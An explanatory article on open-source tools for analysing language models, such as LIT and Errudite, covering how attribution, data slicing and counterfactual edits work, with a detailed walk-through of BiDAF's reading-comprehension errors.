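# Open-Source Tools That Combine Attribution, Data Slicing and Counterfactual Editing for Analysing Language Models

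## Why one tool joins attribution, slicing and edited inputs

Developers use analysis tools to find out how a trained language model uses its input and where it goes wrong. Several of these tools are open source, and the best known is Google's Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), released in 2020. These open-source tools combine three operations that earlier software mostly kept separate: scoring the words of an input by their influence on the output, measuring performance on chosen groups of examples, and changing an input to see whether the output changes.

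Most of the models in question are text classifiers or sequence-to-sequence models (sequence models for short). A text classifier reads a piece of text and returns a score for each label in a fixed set. A sentiment classifier, for instance, labels a film review positive or negative. A sequence model reads one string of words and writes another, one word at a time, as in translation or summarising. Both kinds split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. They then do far too much arithmetic on those numbers for anyone to follow by hand. An accuracy figure measures only how often a model is wrong, and error analysis is the study of where and why.

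*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced LIT, starts from what a developer would want to know about a new model, including why it made a prediction, where it fails and what happens if the input changes. Attribution addresses the first question by giving each part of an input a score that estimates how much it influenced a given output. A salience map displays these scores as shading over the text. To find where the model fails, the developer takes a slice, a subset of the dataset with a shared property, such as all reviews containing "not", and measures performance on it separately. To see what happens if the input changes, the developer makes a counterfactual edit, a controlled change to an input, and runs the model again.

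### How attribution methods score words

Many attribution methods start from the gradient: the rate at which the score f for a label changes as one nudges the numbers in a word's embedding. Write xᵢ for the embedding of word i, a list of m numbers, and gᵢ for the gradient of f with respect to it, also a list of m numbers. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, describe two simple ways to boil gᵢ down to one number per word:

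Gradient norm: ‖gᵢ‖ = √(gᵢ₁² + gᵢ₂² + … + gᵢₘ²)

Gradient times input: gᵢ · xᵢ = gᵢ₁xᵢ₁ + gᵢ₂xᵢ₂ + … + gᵢₘxᵢₘ

The gradient norm measures sensitivity, which is how far a change to a word would move the score. Gradient times input estimates saliency, which is what the word contributes as it stands. Because the norm is never negative, a word that raised the score and a word that lowered it can look the same on a salience map, as *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) illustrates. Gradient times input keeps the sign, but it treats the model as if it were linear, with every word adding its own fixed amount, as *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) makes explicit.

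A word's gradient can also be close to zero when the model is already confident, even if the word mattered a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) addresses this with integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a straight line from a baseline (for text, usually all-zero embeddings) to the real input. The word's score is that average multiplied by the difference between the input and the baseline. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the input and on the baseline, a property called completeness.

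LIME needs no gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier whose outputs the user can read. It deletes random sets of words from the input, runs the classifier on each shortened version, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. Each word's coefficient in the linear model is its score.

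Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed them as a common measure of feature importance under the name SHAP. Imagine adding the d words of an input one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the score moves when word j arrives. The average movement is the word's Shapley value:

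φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out j. Here |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the average score when only the words in S are known. The factorials give the share of orderings in which exactly the words of S come before j. A 20-word sentence has 524,288 such sets for each word, so practical tools approximate the sum.

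Shapley values depend on how one fills the gaps left by absent words. One can use typical values regardless of the words that remain, or values that fit those words. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the two choices give the same Shapley values only when the features are independent. The words of a sentence rarely are. Every method they cover requires a choice of this kind, whether of a baseline, a path or a way of deleting features, and they ask researchers to report that choice along with the scores.

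### A two-word example

A model small enough to check by hand shows how far the choice of method matters. Let

score = 2·great − 3·not·great

where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. "Great" alone scores 2, "not" alone scores 0, and "not great" scores −1.

For gradient times input on "not great", the gradient for "great" is 2 − 3·not = −1 and the gradient for "not" is −3·great = −3. Both inputs are 1, so the word scores are −1 and −3. (The gradient norms are 1 and 3, without signs.)

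Shapley values average each word's effect over the two possible orders of adding the words. Adding "great" first raises the score from 0 to 2, and adding it second lowers the score from 0 to −1, so its average effect is +0.5. Adding "not" changes the score by 0 if it comes first and by −3 if it comes second, so its average effect is −1.5. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline give the same two values.

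So "great" counts against the phrase under one method and in its favour under another, on a model with no hidden parts. LIME can give either answer, depending on how it weights the four versions of the phrase. Equal weights give +0.5 and −1.5, while weights that strongly favour versions close to the original give values that approach −1 and −3.

If scores are additive, deleting a word should subtract its score from the total. The results below compare the two methods' predictions with the true changes.

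| Deleted | True change in score | Gradient times input | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | +1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| "not" | +3 | +3 | +1.5 |
| both words | +1 | +4 | +1 |

Gradient times input gives the right effect for each single deletion but is badly wrong for the double deletion, because it counts the −3 from the combination once for each word. Shapley values split the −3 evenly between the two words, so the total is right but both single deletions are wrong, and the effect of deleting "great" has the wrong direction.

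A better scoring rule would not fix this, because the scores must be −1 and −3 to get the single deletions right but must add up to −1 to get the double deletion right. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) gives the general reason: one number per feature is not enough to record how features interact. Negation is one such interaction, and language contains many others.

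### What each operation leaves open when used alone

Attribution is still a good way to notice problems that an accuracy figure doesn't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. But LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

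Attribution suggests causes but does not test them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that satisfy completeness and a linearity condition, including SHAP and integrated gradients. For reasonably flexible models such as neural networks, and without further assumptions, a user who sees only the scores cannot in general beat random guessing at how the output will respond when a feature changes. A positive score does not imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a zero score does not imply that the feature is irrelevant. The proof covers features that vary continuously, and Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete features with more than a few distinct values. It does not cover a word that is either present or absent, but the same problem occurs in the toy model, where "great" has a Shapley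 value of +0.5 and deleting it raises the score. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that once the question is concrete, running the model many times on changed inputs can do better than elaborate attribution methods, which is a reason to use edits.

Slices have a different weakness. A low score on a slice shows that errors and some property occur together, but the property may not cause the errors. Reviews containing "not", for example, might also be longer or more sarcastic. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, used causal diagrams to analyse this problem for groups of people. Even the best possible predictor will usually perform differently across groups when the groups' data differ, so a gap is weak evidence of a defect in the model. In some of their cases, the gap comes entirely from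 another variable that is more common in one group. They recommend stating one's causal assumptions and reweighting the data to control for such variables. Equal performance across groups also does not establish that a model is fair.

Editing is the best of the three methods for finding causes because it intervenes on the input. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google. The model was asked to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, its explanation gave the range for the inputs 10 and 2 as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. When the investigators' software renamed the two parameters a and b and left the arithmetic alone, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, which showed that the original names had caused it.

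Two details of that experiment show why one edit on one example is not enough. Language models sample their answers with some randomness, so a single before-and-after comparison can come out either way by chance. The team therefore measured every edit over 30 responses. The software also tried other names. "Upper" and "lower" brought the error back, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it, which supports the claim that names suggesting a range trigger the error, rather than the letters a and b themselves. Many other hypotheses failed when the software ran the edit, including ones it had selected as promising. Karvonen and colleagues also filtered out edits that changed several things at once, and behaviours so unstable that any rewording changed them, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna.

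Bastings and Filippova raise a further problem with edits that delete words. The shortened sentence may look like nothing in the training data, and the prediction may drop because the sentence is odd, whatever the missing word contributed. An edit can also miss a real cause. Deleting "Posting" from one of the newsgroup posts may well leave the label unchanged, because "Host" and "Re" are still there.

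### Notice, hypothesise, edit, check

The operations fit together because each supplies something another lacks. Tenney and colleagues describe the aim as letting users "test local hypotheses and validate them over a dataset". In practice, users do this in a loop, and the newsgroup classifier is a convenient example.

A developer notices that a salience map gives weight to the word "Posting", though a slice with a poor score or a strange prediction would also be a good starting point. The developer then forms a hypothesis specific enough to be proved wrong, in this case that the classifier treats "Posting" as evidence of atheism, whatever the post is about. To test it, the developer deletes the word from that post and reruns the model. If the atheism score falls, the result supports the hypothesis, but only for that post. The developer then collects every post that contains "Posting", deletes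 the word from each, and counts how many labels change. Deleting another header word from the same posts gives a baseline, since any deletion might affect the classifier a little.

The count helps distinguish an effect peculiar to one example from a general pattern in the model's behaviour, but it does not remove a flaw that all the edits share. If every deletion also leaves the header ungrammatical, a thousand deletions have the same defect as one. The test therefore needs the control edit, and preferably a second kind of edit as well, such as adding "Posting" to posts that lack it.

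The loop rarely ends after one pass. Ribeiro and colleagues report that without the headers, the classifier relied on the names of frequent posters, which would not generalise either. A developer would then repeat the loop for those names.

Testing edited inputs by hand is tedious because a dataset may hold thousands of matching posts, and someone has to find and edit each one, rerun the model and compare the results. Errudite, a 2019 tool for error analysis, automated this with rewrite rules, which are search-and-replace instructions that apply one edit to every example in a slice. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) argue that such a tool is needed because a feature that is common among a model's errors may not cause them, and manual edits suit spot checks but do not scale.

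### The separate tools of 2018 to 2020

Before the integrated tools, a developer could find good software for almost every step of the loop, but it was spread across separate programs.

*AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019), from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of California, Irvine, concentrated on single examples. It offered three gradient-based salience maps (the plain gradient, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) and two automatic ways of changing the input. HotFlip uses the gradient to pick word swaps that will change the prediction, while input reduction removes as many words as it can without changing the prediction. The toolkit covered six tasks, from reading comprehension to finding names in text, and a developer could apply it to a new model for a supported task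 by changing one line of code.

Most of the demonstrations suggest explanations without testing them. In one, the language model BERT fills a gap in a sentence about someone who "rushed to the emergency room to see her patient". It gives "nurse" a probability of 47.1% and "doctor" 10.0%, and the salience map highlights "her" and "emergency". The toolkit reduces each word's gradient to a norm, so the shading doesn't show whether "her" pushed the model towards "nurse" or away from it. Changing "her" to "his" would show this for one sentence, but calling it a bias of the model would require testing many similar sentences. HotFlip does edit inputs, but its edits are selected to change the prediction. It turned a positive film review negative by changing a recommendation "to anyone" into one "to inadequate", which is little evidence of how the classifier handles sentences that people write. Developers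 could run the methods in batches without the visual interface, but the toolkit had no way to define a slice and test a hypothesis on it.

Google's What-If Tool had the opposite strengths. It treats the model as a black box and works best on tabular data, where each example is a row of named values. An ordinary laptop could load about 100,000 rows. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes how users can edit a row and rerun the model, slice performance by one feature or a combination of two, and plot how the prediction changes as one value varies. Users can also find the most similar row that got a different prediction. The tool labels that row a counterfactual, although it is an existing example rather than an edited one.

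Their running example shows why an edit is more informative alongside other views of the data. It uses two models that predict from census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. For one person, raising capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000 lifted the neural network's score for high income from 0.336 to 0.991. But higher capital gains did not always raise the score. The most similar person whom the network classed as a high earner had none, and a plot over the whole range explained why. The network gave small gains a lower score than either no gains or large ones. About 90% of the people in the data had no capital gains, so the pattern matters for most of them.

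The same data illustrate the warning about slices. Both models were more accurate for women than for men, but women in the data were much less likely to be high earners, so a model that labelled everyone a low earner would also have been more accurate for women.

The tool also helped with a production system. A researcher loaded 2,000 examples, saw that the plot for one feature was flat on every example, and traced this to a previously unnoticed bug that had kept the feature from reaching the model in use. The design has gaps for language, however, because a sentence has no ready-made columns to slice by, and a tool with access only to inputs and outputs cannot use gradients to score words.

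*Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) analyses sequence models, chiefly those used for translation. It divides translation into five stages: encoding the source sentence, representing the words produced so far, attention (which weights the source words for each output word), predicting the next word, and searching for the best whole sentence. In its main example, a model translated a German sentence meaning "The longest journeys begin, when it gets dark in the streets" as "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets", leaving out the word "dunkel" (dark).

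The analyst in the case checks each stage of the model. For the model's internal representation of "dunkel", the tool retrieves the closest matches from the training data. Most are sentences about darkness, so the encoding looks sound. A similar check finds no problem in the stage that tracks the output so far, and attention is strongly focused on "dunkel". At the critical position, however, the model gives "to" a slightly higher probability than "dark". The search keeps several candidate sentences, so it should have been able to recover from this small error, but "dark" was never among the candidates. When the analyst clicks on "dark" to force it into the output, the model completes the sentence correctly.

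This is close to the full loop, with a specific hypothesis for each stage and an edit at the end. Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Bastings and Filippova argue against using attention weights to show which input words mattered, because the representation of one word may already contain information from others by the time the model computes those weights. Forcing the word gives stronger evidence because it is an intervention, but it covers only one sentence, and Strobelt and colleagues call the result a local fix. Their case study does not examine a slice of data to find how many of the model's other mistranslations come from too narrow a search.

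Offline dashboards such as TensorFlow Model Analysis could process much larger datasets than an interactive tool but, according to Tenney and colleagues, offered only aggregate metrics. A developer who learned there that a model did badly on some group would then have to open another program to look at a sentence, and perhaps a third to change it. Tenney and colleagues estimate that switching tools, or adapting a new method from research code, could take days. In *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, Google's announcement of LIT, Wexler and Tenney (2020) also complain that each technique often needed its own software. Wexler had previously led the paper on the What-If Tool, and LIT took over its interactive approach while adding the salience maps and text generation that language models needed. Errudite had taken a similar approach a year earlier but was narrower in scope, with reading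 comprehension as its main test case.

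## Errudite: testing the causes of reading-comprehension errors

Wu and colleagues, at the University of Washington and Microsoft Research, demonstrated Errudite mainly on reading comprehension, in which a model reads a passage and answers a question about it. They used SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a span, an unbroken run of words in the paragraph.

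The model they analysed, BiDAF, comes from *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016). BiDAF compares every word of the passage with every word of the question. It then gives each position in the passage one probability of starting the answer and another of ending it, and returns the span with the highest product of the two. Researchers score its answers by exact match, the percentage that agree word for word with a human answer, and by F1, which gives partial credit for shared words, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect answer. BiDAF has about 2.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, but the same problems of method would arise with a model of any size.

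### Error categories assigned by hand

Seo and colleagues analysed BiDAF's errors in the usual way for the time, by reading 50 randomly chosen wrong answers and sorting them into six categories. Half had imprecise boundaries, as when the model answered "1 to 7" and the reference answer was "articles 1 to 7". Another 28% involved complicated or ambiguous syntax, 14% involved paraphrase and 4% required outside knowledge. Of the remaining two errors, one involved a question that needed several sentences to answer, and the other a fault in how the software had split the text into words.

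Wu and colleagues surveyed ten papers with analyses of this kind. The samples ranged from 50 to 200 errors, with an average of 85.5, and often covered less than 5% of a model's errors. Samples this small give imprecise estimates. If 25 of 50 sampled errors fall into a category, the 95% confidence interval for its true share runs from about 36% to 64%.

A larger sample would not make the categories clearer. The claim "the model is bad on long questions" leaves "long" undefined, so two researchers could agree with it and still count different errors.

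Analysts who read only wrong answers also can't tell whether a property they find there is just as common among right answers. Rondeau and Hazen (2018) had already made this objection in *Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset*. They collected the answers of six models, including two versions of BiDAF, to the 10,570 questions in SQuAD's development set (the part used for testing during development). They then checked whether each proposed explanation could separate the questions that all six models answered exactly from the rest. Reading difficulty could not, since a standard grade-level formula scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Someone who saw a wrong answer about a dense passage might have blamed the passage, without noticing that the models did about as well on dense passages as on easier ones.

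Such analyses also rarely tested for causes. *Comparative Analysis of Neural QA models on SQuAD* (2018), one of the ten surveyed papers, reports many boundary errors for BiDAF and suggests that a better output layer might help, but it leaves a deeper search for root causes to future work.

One of Wu and colleagues' examples shows why reading an error is often not enough to explain it. The question is who created the 2005 theme for the television series Doctor Who. The passage mentions John Debney, who made a new arrangement in 1996, and then Murray Gold, who provided one when the series returned in 2005. BiDAF answered John Debney. Debney's name may have acted as a distractor, a wrong candidate of the same type as the correct answer. Or the model may have failed to connect "the series" in the second sentence with "Doctor Who" in the first. Both could be true, and an analyst with many errors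 to label will probably write down whichever explanation comes to mind first.

Wu and colleagues respond with three principles. Researchers should define a suspected cause precisely enough for others to reproduce the slice. They should examine every relevant example, including the ones the model gets right. And they should test the suspected cause with a counterfactual edit.

### How the query language works

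Errudite lets users define slices in a small query language. Its basic elements are targets, which pick out a piece of text: the question (q), the passage (c, for context), the correct answer (g, for ground truth) and model m's prediction, p(m). Users can nest targets, so sentence(g) is the sentence that contains the correct answer.

Extractors compute a property of a target. For example, length(q) counts the words in the question, ENT(g) gives the answer's entity type, such as PERSON or DATE, and f1(m) gives the model's F1 score on that example. overlap(q, sentence(g)) gives the share of question words that also occur in the sentence containing the answer, which is only 0.25 for the Doctor Who question.

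In Errudite, operators such as "and", "equals" and "greater than" combine attributes like question length, entity type and part of speech into a condition. A researcher can define "long questions" as length(q) > 20, and another can rerun that condition on a different model. Although the condition is exact, it can still select the wrong examples, because automatic taggers supply the entity types and parts of speech.

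Users don't have to write every query from scratch. When a user highlights some text, Errudite suggests related queries. It ranks the patterns that match the highlighted text by a usefulness score:

usefulness = error rate ÷ |coverage − 50%|

Coverage is the share of the dataset that the pattern matches. If the user highlights "John" in BiDAF's answer, the pattern for a singular proper noun has an error rate of 27.1% and coverage of 35.7%, so its score is 27.1 ÷ 14.3, or 1.90. The literal word "john" covers only 0.4% of the data and scores 0.40. The formula strongly favours large slices. In a second dataset, a pattern with an error rate of 62.9% scored only 1.27 because it covered 0.6% of the questions. Users looking for rare but severe failures would therefore do better to write the query by hand. Later tools such as *iSEA* (2022) search for high-error slices automatically.

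### The distractor hypothesis, line by line

Four of the ten experts in Wu and colleagues' user study independently suggested that BiDAF is good at recognising what type of answer a question needs but often picks the wrong candidate of that type. The experts had numbers in mind, but the paper's main example tests the idea on all entity types. The query adds one condition at a time, and Errudite displays the model's accuracy at each step.

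| Condition added | Meaning | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | all questions | 68% |
| ENT(g) != "" | the correct answer is a named entity | 80% |
| count(token(c, pattern=ENT(g))) > count(token(g, pattern=ENT(g))) | the passage has more words of that entity type than the answer does | 79% |
| ENT(g) == ENT(p(m)) | the prediction has the same entity type as the answer | 88% |
| f1(m) == 0 | the prediction shares no words with the answer | 0%, by definition |

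The complete query returns 192 errors, or 5.7% of BiDAF's errors, and in every one the model chose a wrong span of the right type. The earlier steps also include questions that BiDAF answered correctly. In those steps, the presence of distractors hardly seems to matter, since exact match is 79% with them and 80% for entity answers in general. Wu and colleagues conclude that BiDAF is not particularly worse when potential distractors are present, though an analyst who saw only the 192 errors would probably consider the hypothesis confirmed. The experts who had believed the hypothesis rejected or revised it after building similar slices.

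But these figures are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they look, because the 80% slice includes the 79% slice. If half of the entity questions had distractors, accuracy on those without them would be about 81%, but if nine in ten had distractors, it would be about 89%, a gap of ten points. Measuring the gap directly takes one more query, for entity answers with no distractor in the passage.

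The rise to 88% also results partly from the filter itself. An exactly correct answer nearly always has the correct entity type, so requiring the predicted and correct answers to match in type removes almost only errors, which necessarily raises accuracy. The condition for distractors is also loose. It counts words of the right type anywhere in the passage, including a second mention of the correct person's name.

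Rondeau and Hazen's results suggest that distractors do have some effect. On the same development set, the share of questions that all six models answered exactly fell as the number of same-type entities in the passage rose. The models also did better when many words from the question appeared near the correct answer. Rondeau and Hazen summarise this behaviour as a simple strategy of working out which types of answer are acceptable, then choosing the span of that type with the most question words nearby. They doubt that the models literally follow these steps, and their evidence is correlational. Still, if the description is roughly right, a distractor should do little harm unless it is near words from the question.

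### Replacing the distractor with "#"

Wu and colleagues needed to remove the distractors to find out whether they cause the 192 errors. Errudite's rewrite rules have the form rewrite(target, from → to), and either side of the arrow can include grammatical categories. For example, one rule changes "who" plus any verb to "what person" plus the same verb. A user can also edit one example by hand, and Errudite will suggest rules that would make the same change in other examples.

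For the distractor test, the rule replaces whatever the model predicted with a meaningless symbol:

rewrite(c, STRING(p(m)) → "#")

In the Doctor Who passage, "John Debney" becomes "#". Errudite makes the corresponding change in all 192 passages and runs BiDAF again.

- In 91 cases (47%, which the paper gives as 48%), the model switches to the correct answer.
- In 56 cases (29%), it switches to a different wrong answer, which is almost always another distractor.
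- In 45 cases (23%), it chooses the same span as before, although the span now contains "#".

Wu and colleagues conclude that distractors are confusing the model in the first set of cases, and that other factors must be involved where the prediction does not change. The second set also fits the hypothesis, since a passage with several distractors may still contain another that confuses the model when the first is removed. The 45 unchanged answers are perhaps the most informative, because BiDAF, which selects positions in a passage, kept the same position even after the name or number was removed. The surrounding words may be drawing the model to that position, as one would expect from Rondeau and Hazen's description.

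The slice and edit results seem to conflict because they measure different things. The slice estimates how often BiDAF fails when a passage contains distractors. The edit estimates how often removing a distractor helps when BiDAF has wrongly chosen it. Distractors can be harmless in most passages and still cause many of the errors in which one was chosen. The difference matters to a developer deciding what to fix. Correcting all 192 errors would raise exact match on the development set by only 1.8 percentage points.

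The opposite edit, adding a distractor, shows how much harm distractors can do. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, wrote software that turns a question into a misleading statement. Given "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it changes "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", then inserts a made-up answer to produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the true answer.

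Adding one of these sentences to the end of each passage cut BiDAF's average F1 from 75.5 to 45.7 out of 100. People answering the same questions fell only from 92.6 to 89.2, so the passages were still clear to them. Jia and Liang designed their sentences to share many words with the question, unlike most of the other names and numbers in a Wikipedia paragraph. This may be why BiDAF does badly with these sentences even though it handles ordinary distractors well.

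### What a control edit would add

The 91 corrected answers have no baseline for comparison. All 192 predictions were initially wrong, so no edit could have made the total worse, and almost any change to the text might have corrected a few close decisions. Replacing an unrelated word in each passage with "#" would measure this effect. If that corrected 20 answers, only the other 71 corrections would count as evidence about distractors.

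A second control would test whether the entity type matters. Deleting the model's first choice forces it to choose again (unless it selects the "#" left in its place), and its second choice may be correct whatever was wrong with the first. Errudite could apply the same rule to errors in which the prediction had the wrong entity type. If just as many of those became correct, the results would be weak evidence that the model confuses entities of the same type.

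The "#" symbol is also a problem, because nobody would write "# created a new arrangement". *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains what can go wrong with placeholders. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a researcher then replaces a word with a mask symbol that never appeared in the training data. Because the model has learned nothing about the symbol, its output depends largely on accidents such as its random starting weights.

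Hase and colleagues also point out that, for a given trained model, the swap did cause the change in the output. Likewise, the rewrite here did correct 91 answers, but it both removed a name or number and added a strange symbol, and the result doesn't show which of the two mattered. Hase and colleagues' solution is to train the model on texts with words removed, so that such texts are no longer unfamiliar. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. But it produces a new model, so it doesn't help explain the errors of an existing one.

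A more practical check is to repeat the test with natural wording, such as "a composer" in place of "John Debney". *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) supports this approach, reporting that erased words and placeholders often made a text abnormal for an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma model, whereas fluent replacements from a second language model did not. If "a composer" and "#" corrected about the same number of answers, the symbol's oddness would be unlikely to explain the corrections.

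### Two smaller tests with mixed results

Wu and colleagues also tested the category that Seo and colleagues had called incorrect preprocessing. When a passage gives a chemist's dates as "1641-1679", BiDAF's software treats the whole string as one word. Asked when he died, the model returns "1641-1679" and gets an F1 of zero, because that word does not match the correct answer, "1679".

A query for errors of this kind, in which the prediction contains the correct answer only as part of a longer word, returned 26 examples. A rewrite rule that put spaces around hyphens applied to 13 of them. After the change, the model answered four correctly, gave the same answer as before in five (now with spaces) and gave a different wrong answer in four. The words had been split wrongly in all 13 cases, but correcting this fixed fewer than a third of the errors. Someone labelling the errors by hand would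 have recorded all 13 as preprocessing errors.

The other test came from two participants in the user study, who had both noticed that BiDAF did badly on "why" questions. One saw that its answers to these questions had unnecessary words at both ends, while its answers to "what" questions were shorter. He wrote a rule to turn "Why" plus a verb into "What is the reason that". The rule changed 151 questions, of which 46 got shorter answers and six got longer ones. F1 improved for 19 questions, and in 13 of those the answer had shrunk to roughly the right length.

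So the new wording helped in about one case in eight. As printed, though, the rule also deletes the verb, so it would turn "Why is Priestley usually given credit…" into "What is the reason that Priestley usually given credit…". The broken grammar may have affected the result in either direction.

The other participant examined the 40 "why" questions whose passages contained "because". Most of BiDAF's answers came directly after that word, and deleting it made the predictions worse, which suggests that the model relied on it. For the Priestley question, however, the model had not used an apparently helpful "because", and deleting the word did not change its answer. The participant suspected that the model was matching patterns instead, since the words around its answer all appeared in the question.

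### Ten experts and one description

Wu and colleagues recruited ten people with experience in reading comprehension for 90-minute sessions. Four were graduate students and six were researchers or engineers in industry. They had developed an average of 3.1 reading-comprehension models each. After a tour of Errudite, they tried to reproduce Seo and colleagues' error categories on the whole development set, then explored BiDAF freely while thinking aloud. They gave ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

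In the first task, participants read Seo and colleagues' description of boundary errors and wrote queries to find errors that fit it. They were very confident that their slices matched the description, with an average rating of 4.8. Yet the share of BiDAF's errors in each slice ranged from 13.8% to 45.2%.

Two participants defined "imprecise answer boundaries" in different but reasonable ways. One counted any prediction that was off by no more than two words at either end, which covered 22.1% of errors. The other counted any inexact answer with an F1 above 0.7, which covered 13.8%. They also disagreed about predictions that resembled the correct answer but came from a different part of the passage. The first refined his query to exclude these cases, while the second decided that only the returned text mattered.

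Participants disagreed more openly about the other categories. For errors that require several sentences, their slices averaged 13.5% of errors, compared with 2% in Seo and colleagues' sample, and the average confidence rating was only 2.8. For paraphrase, Wu and colleagues supplied a query and asked how well it fitted. Six of the ten participants objected to Seo and colleagues' example of the category. Some took paraphrase to mean that the question and the answer's sentence used different words for the same thing, while others took it to mean that the prediction reworded the correct answer.

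Ten specialists read the same description and produced slices whose sizes differed by more than a factor of three. This shows that the description was ambiguous, even without a comparison group. It is less direct evidence about hand labelling, because the participants wrote queries and did not label the same 50 errors, and people who disagree about a general definition might still agree about most individual cases. But a published percentage for "boundary errors" means little to readers who can't tell which definition was used.

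In the exploration task, participants reported an average of 2.1 findings each. One participant confirmed that BiDAF often fails when a sentence without the answer shares many words with the question. The slice of such cases contained about 18% of the errors. Participants rated their findings 3.7 on average for importance and 4.0 for confidence that they were correct. They rated Errudite 4.9 for making insights easier to find than existing methods.

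These results are much harder to interpret. Nobody did the same task with ordinary scripts or a spreadsheet, so we can't tell whether 2.1 findings is a lot. When participants gave the 4.9 rating, they were comparing a tool they had just used with their memories of other methods, and they were reporting to the people who had built it. They also judged whether their own findings were correct, even though they had just been confident while disagreeing with one another in the boundary task. The study shows that experts can learn enough of the query language in one session to express and revise their own hypotheses, but not that Errudite leads to more discoveries, or more accurate ones, than another method would.

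The participants' ratings of the individual features are more useful because the same ten people rated all of them. Queries averaged 4.8, the charts of how properties are distributed 4.3, and query suggestions and rewrite rules 3.6 each. Ratings also varied more for rewrite rules than for queries, with standard deviations of 1.11 and 0.40. Wu and colleagues suspect that rewrite rules take longer to learn than one session allows. A few participants also worried that an edit might have unintended side effects, and the "#" test and the rule for "why" questions both suggest that they were right.

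### Where the hypotheses come from

Errudite combines slicing and editing but has no attribution. Users get ideas to test by reading examples, looking at charts and following the suggested queries. Attribution might have helped with the 45 cases in which BiDAF still chose the span containing "#". If nearby words that also occur in the question had received high scores, the user would have had specific words to edit next.

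In her doctoral dissertation, *Interactive AI Model Debugging and Correction*, Wu (2022) acknowledges the related weakness that hand-written filters depend on the user's expertise and can produce unrepresentative slices. Her later tools automate more of the search. Tempura groups similar questions by replacing some of their words with grammatical categories, and Polyjuice uses a language model to generate varied edits. A developer testing a sentiment classifier might think of changing "is great" to "is not great" but overlook "could have been great".

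Errudite's graphical interface is also limited to reading comprehension and questions about images, and Wu and colleagues say in the code repository that they do not expect anyone to extend it to other tasks. For other tasks, developers can use most of the functions from Python notebooks, but without the suggestions that appear when a user highlights text.

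## How the Language Interpretability Tool is built

Tenney and colleagues name Errudite as the existing tool most like LIT. But Errudite's graphical interface covers only two tasks, and they wanted a single interface for models that classify text, translate it, summarise it or label parts of a sentence. Such an interface has to handle inputs other than a passage with a question, and outputs other than a span of text.

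The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) has five design principles. It should be flexible enough for a wide range of language tasks. It should be extensible, so that researchers can adapt it to work its designers had not planned for. Its parts should be modular, meaning self-contained, portable and simple to write. It should be framework-agnostic, accepting any model that can be run from Python, whether the model is built with TensorFlow or PyTorch or hosted on a remote server. Finally, it should be easy to use, so that adding a model or dataset takes little code.

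These principles partly conflict. AllenNLP Interpret needed only one line of code to support a new model because it used the internals of a single framework. LIT does not have that advantage, and most of its design is meant to keep the extra work of adding a model small.

### A browser front end and a Python server

LIT's front end is a single web page made up of panels called modules, such as the data table, the metrics table and the salience maps. Its back end is a Python server that holds the models, the datasets and the analysis code. Researchers can therefore keep a model in the language they wrote it in, while the browser handles the interactive graphics.

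The modules communicate indirectly, through shared objects called services. These hold the information that several modules need, including the active models, the dataset and the user's selection. Each module updates when relevant information in the services changes, so a developer can add a module without rewriting the others. The *Frontend Developer Guide* from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR), one of the two Google Research teams that created LIT, describes this pattern in detail.

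The server is stateless, meaning it does not track what each user has selected or opened. The browser keeps that information and puts much of it in the page's web address, so a user can share a view by sending a link. The server does cache the models' predictions, which lets analysis components reuse them without storing their own copies. Tenney and colleagues credit the cache with making interactive use possible for large models of the time, such as BERT and the text generator GPT-2.

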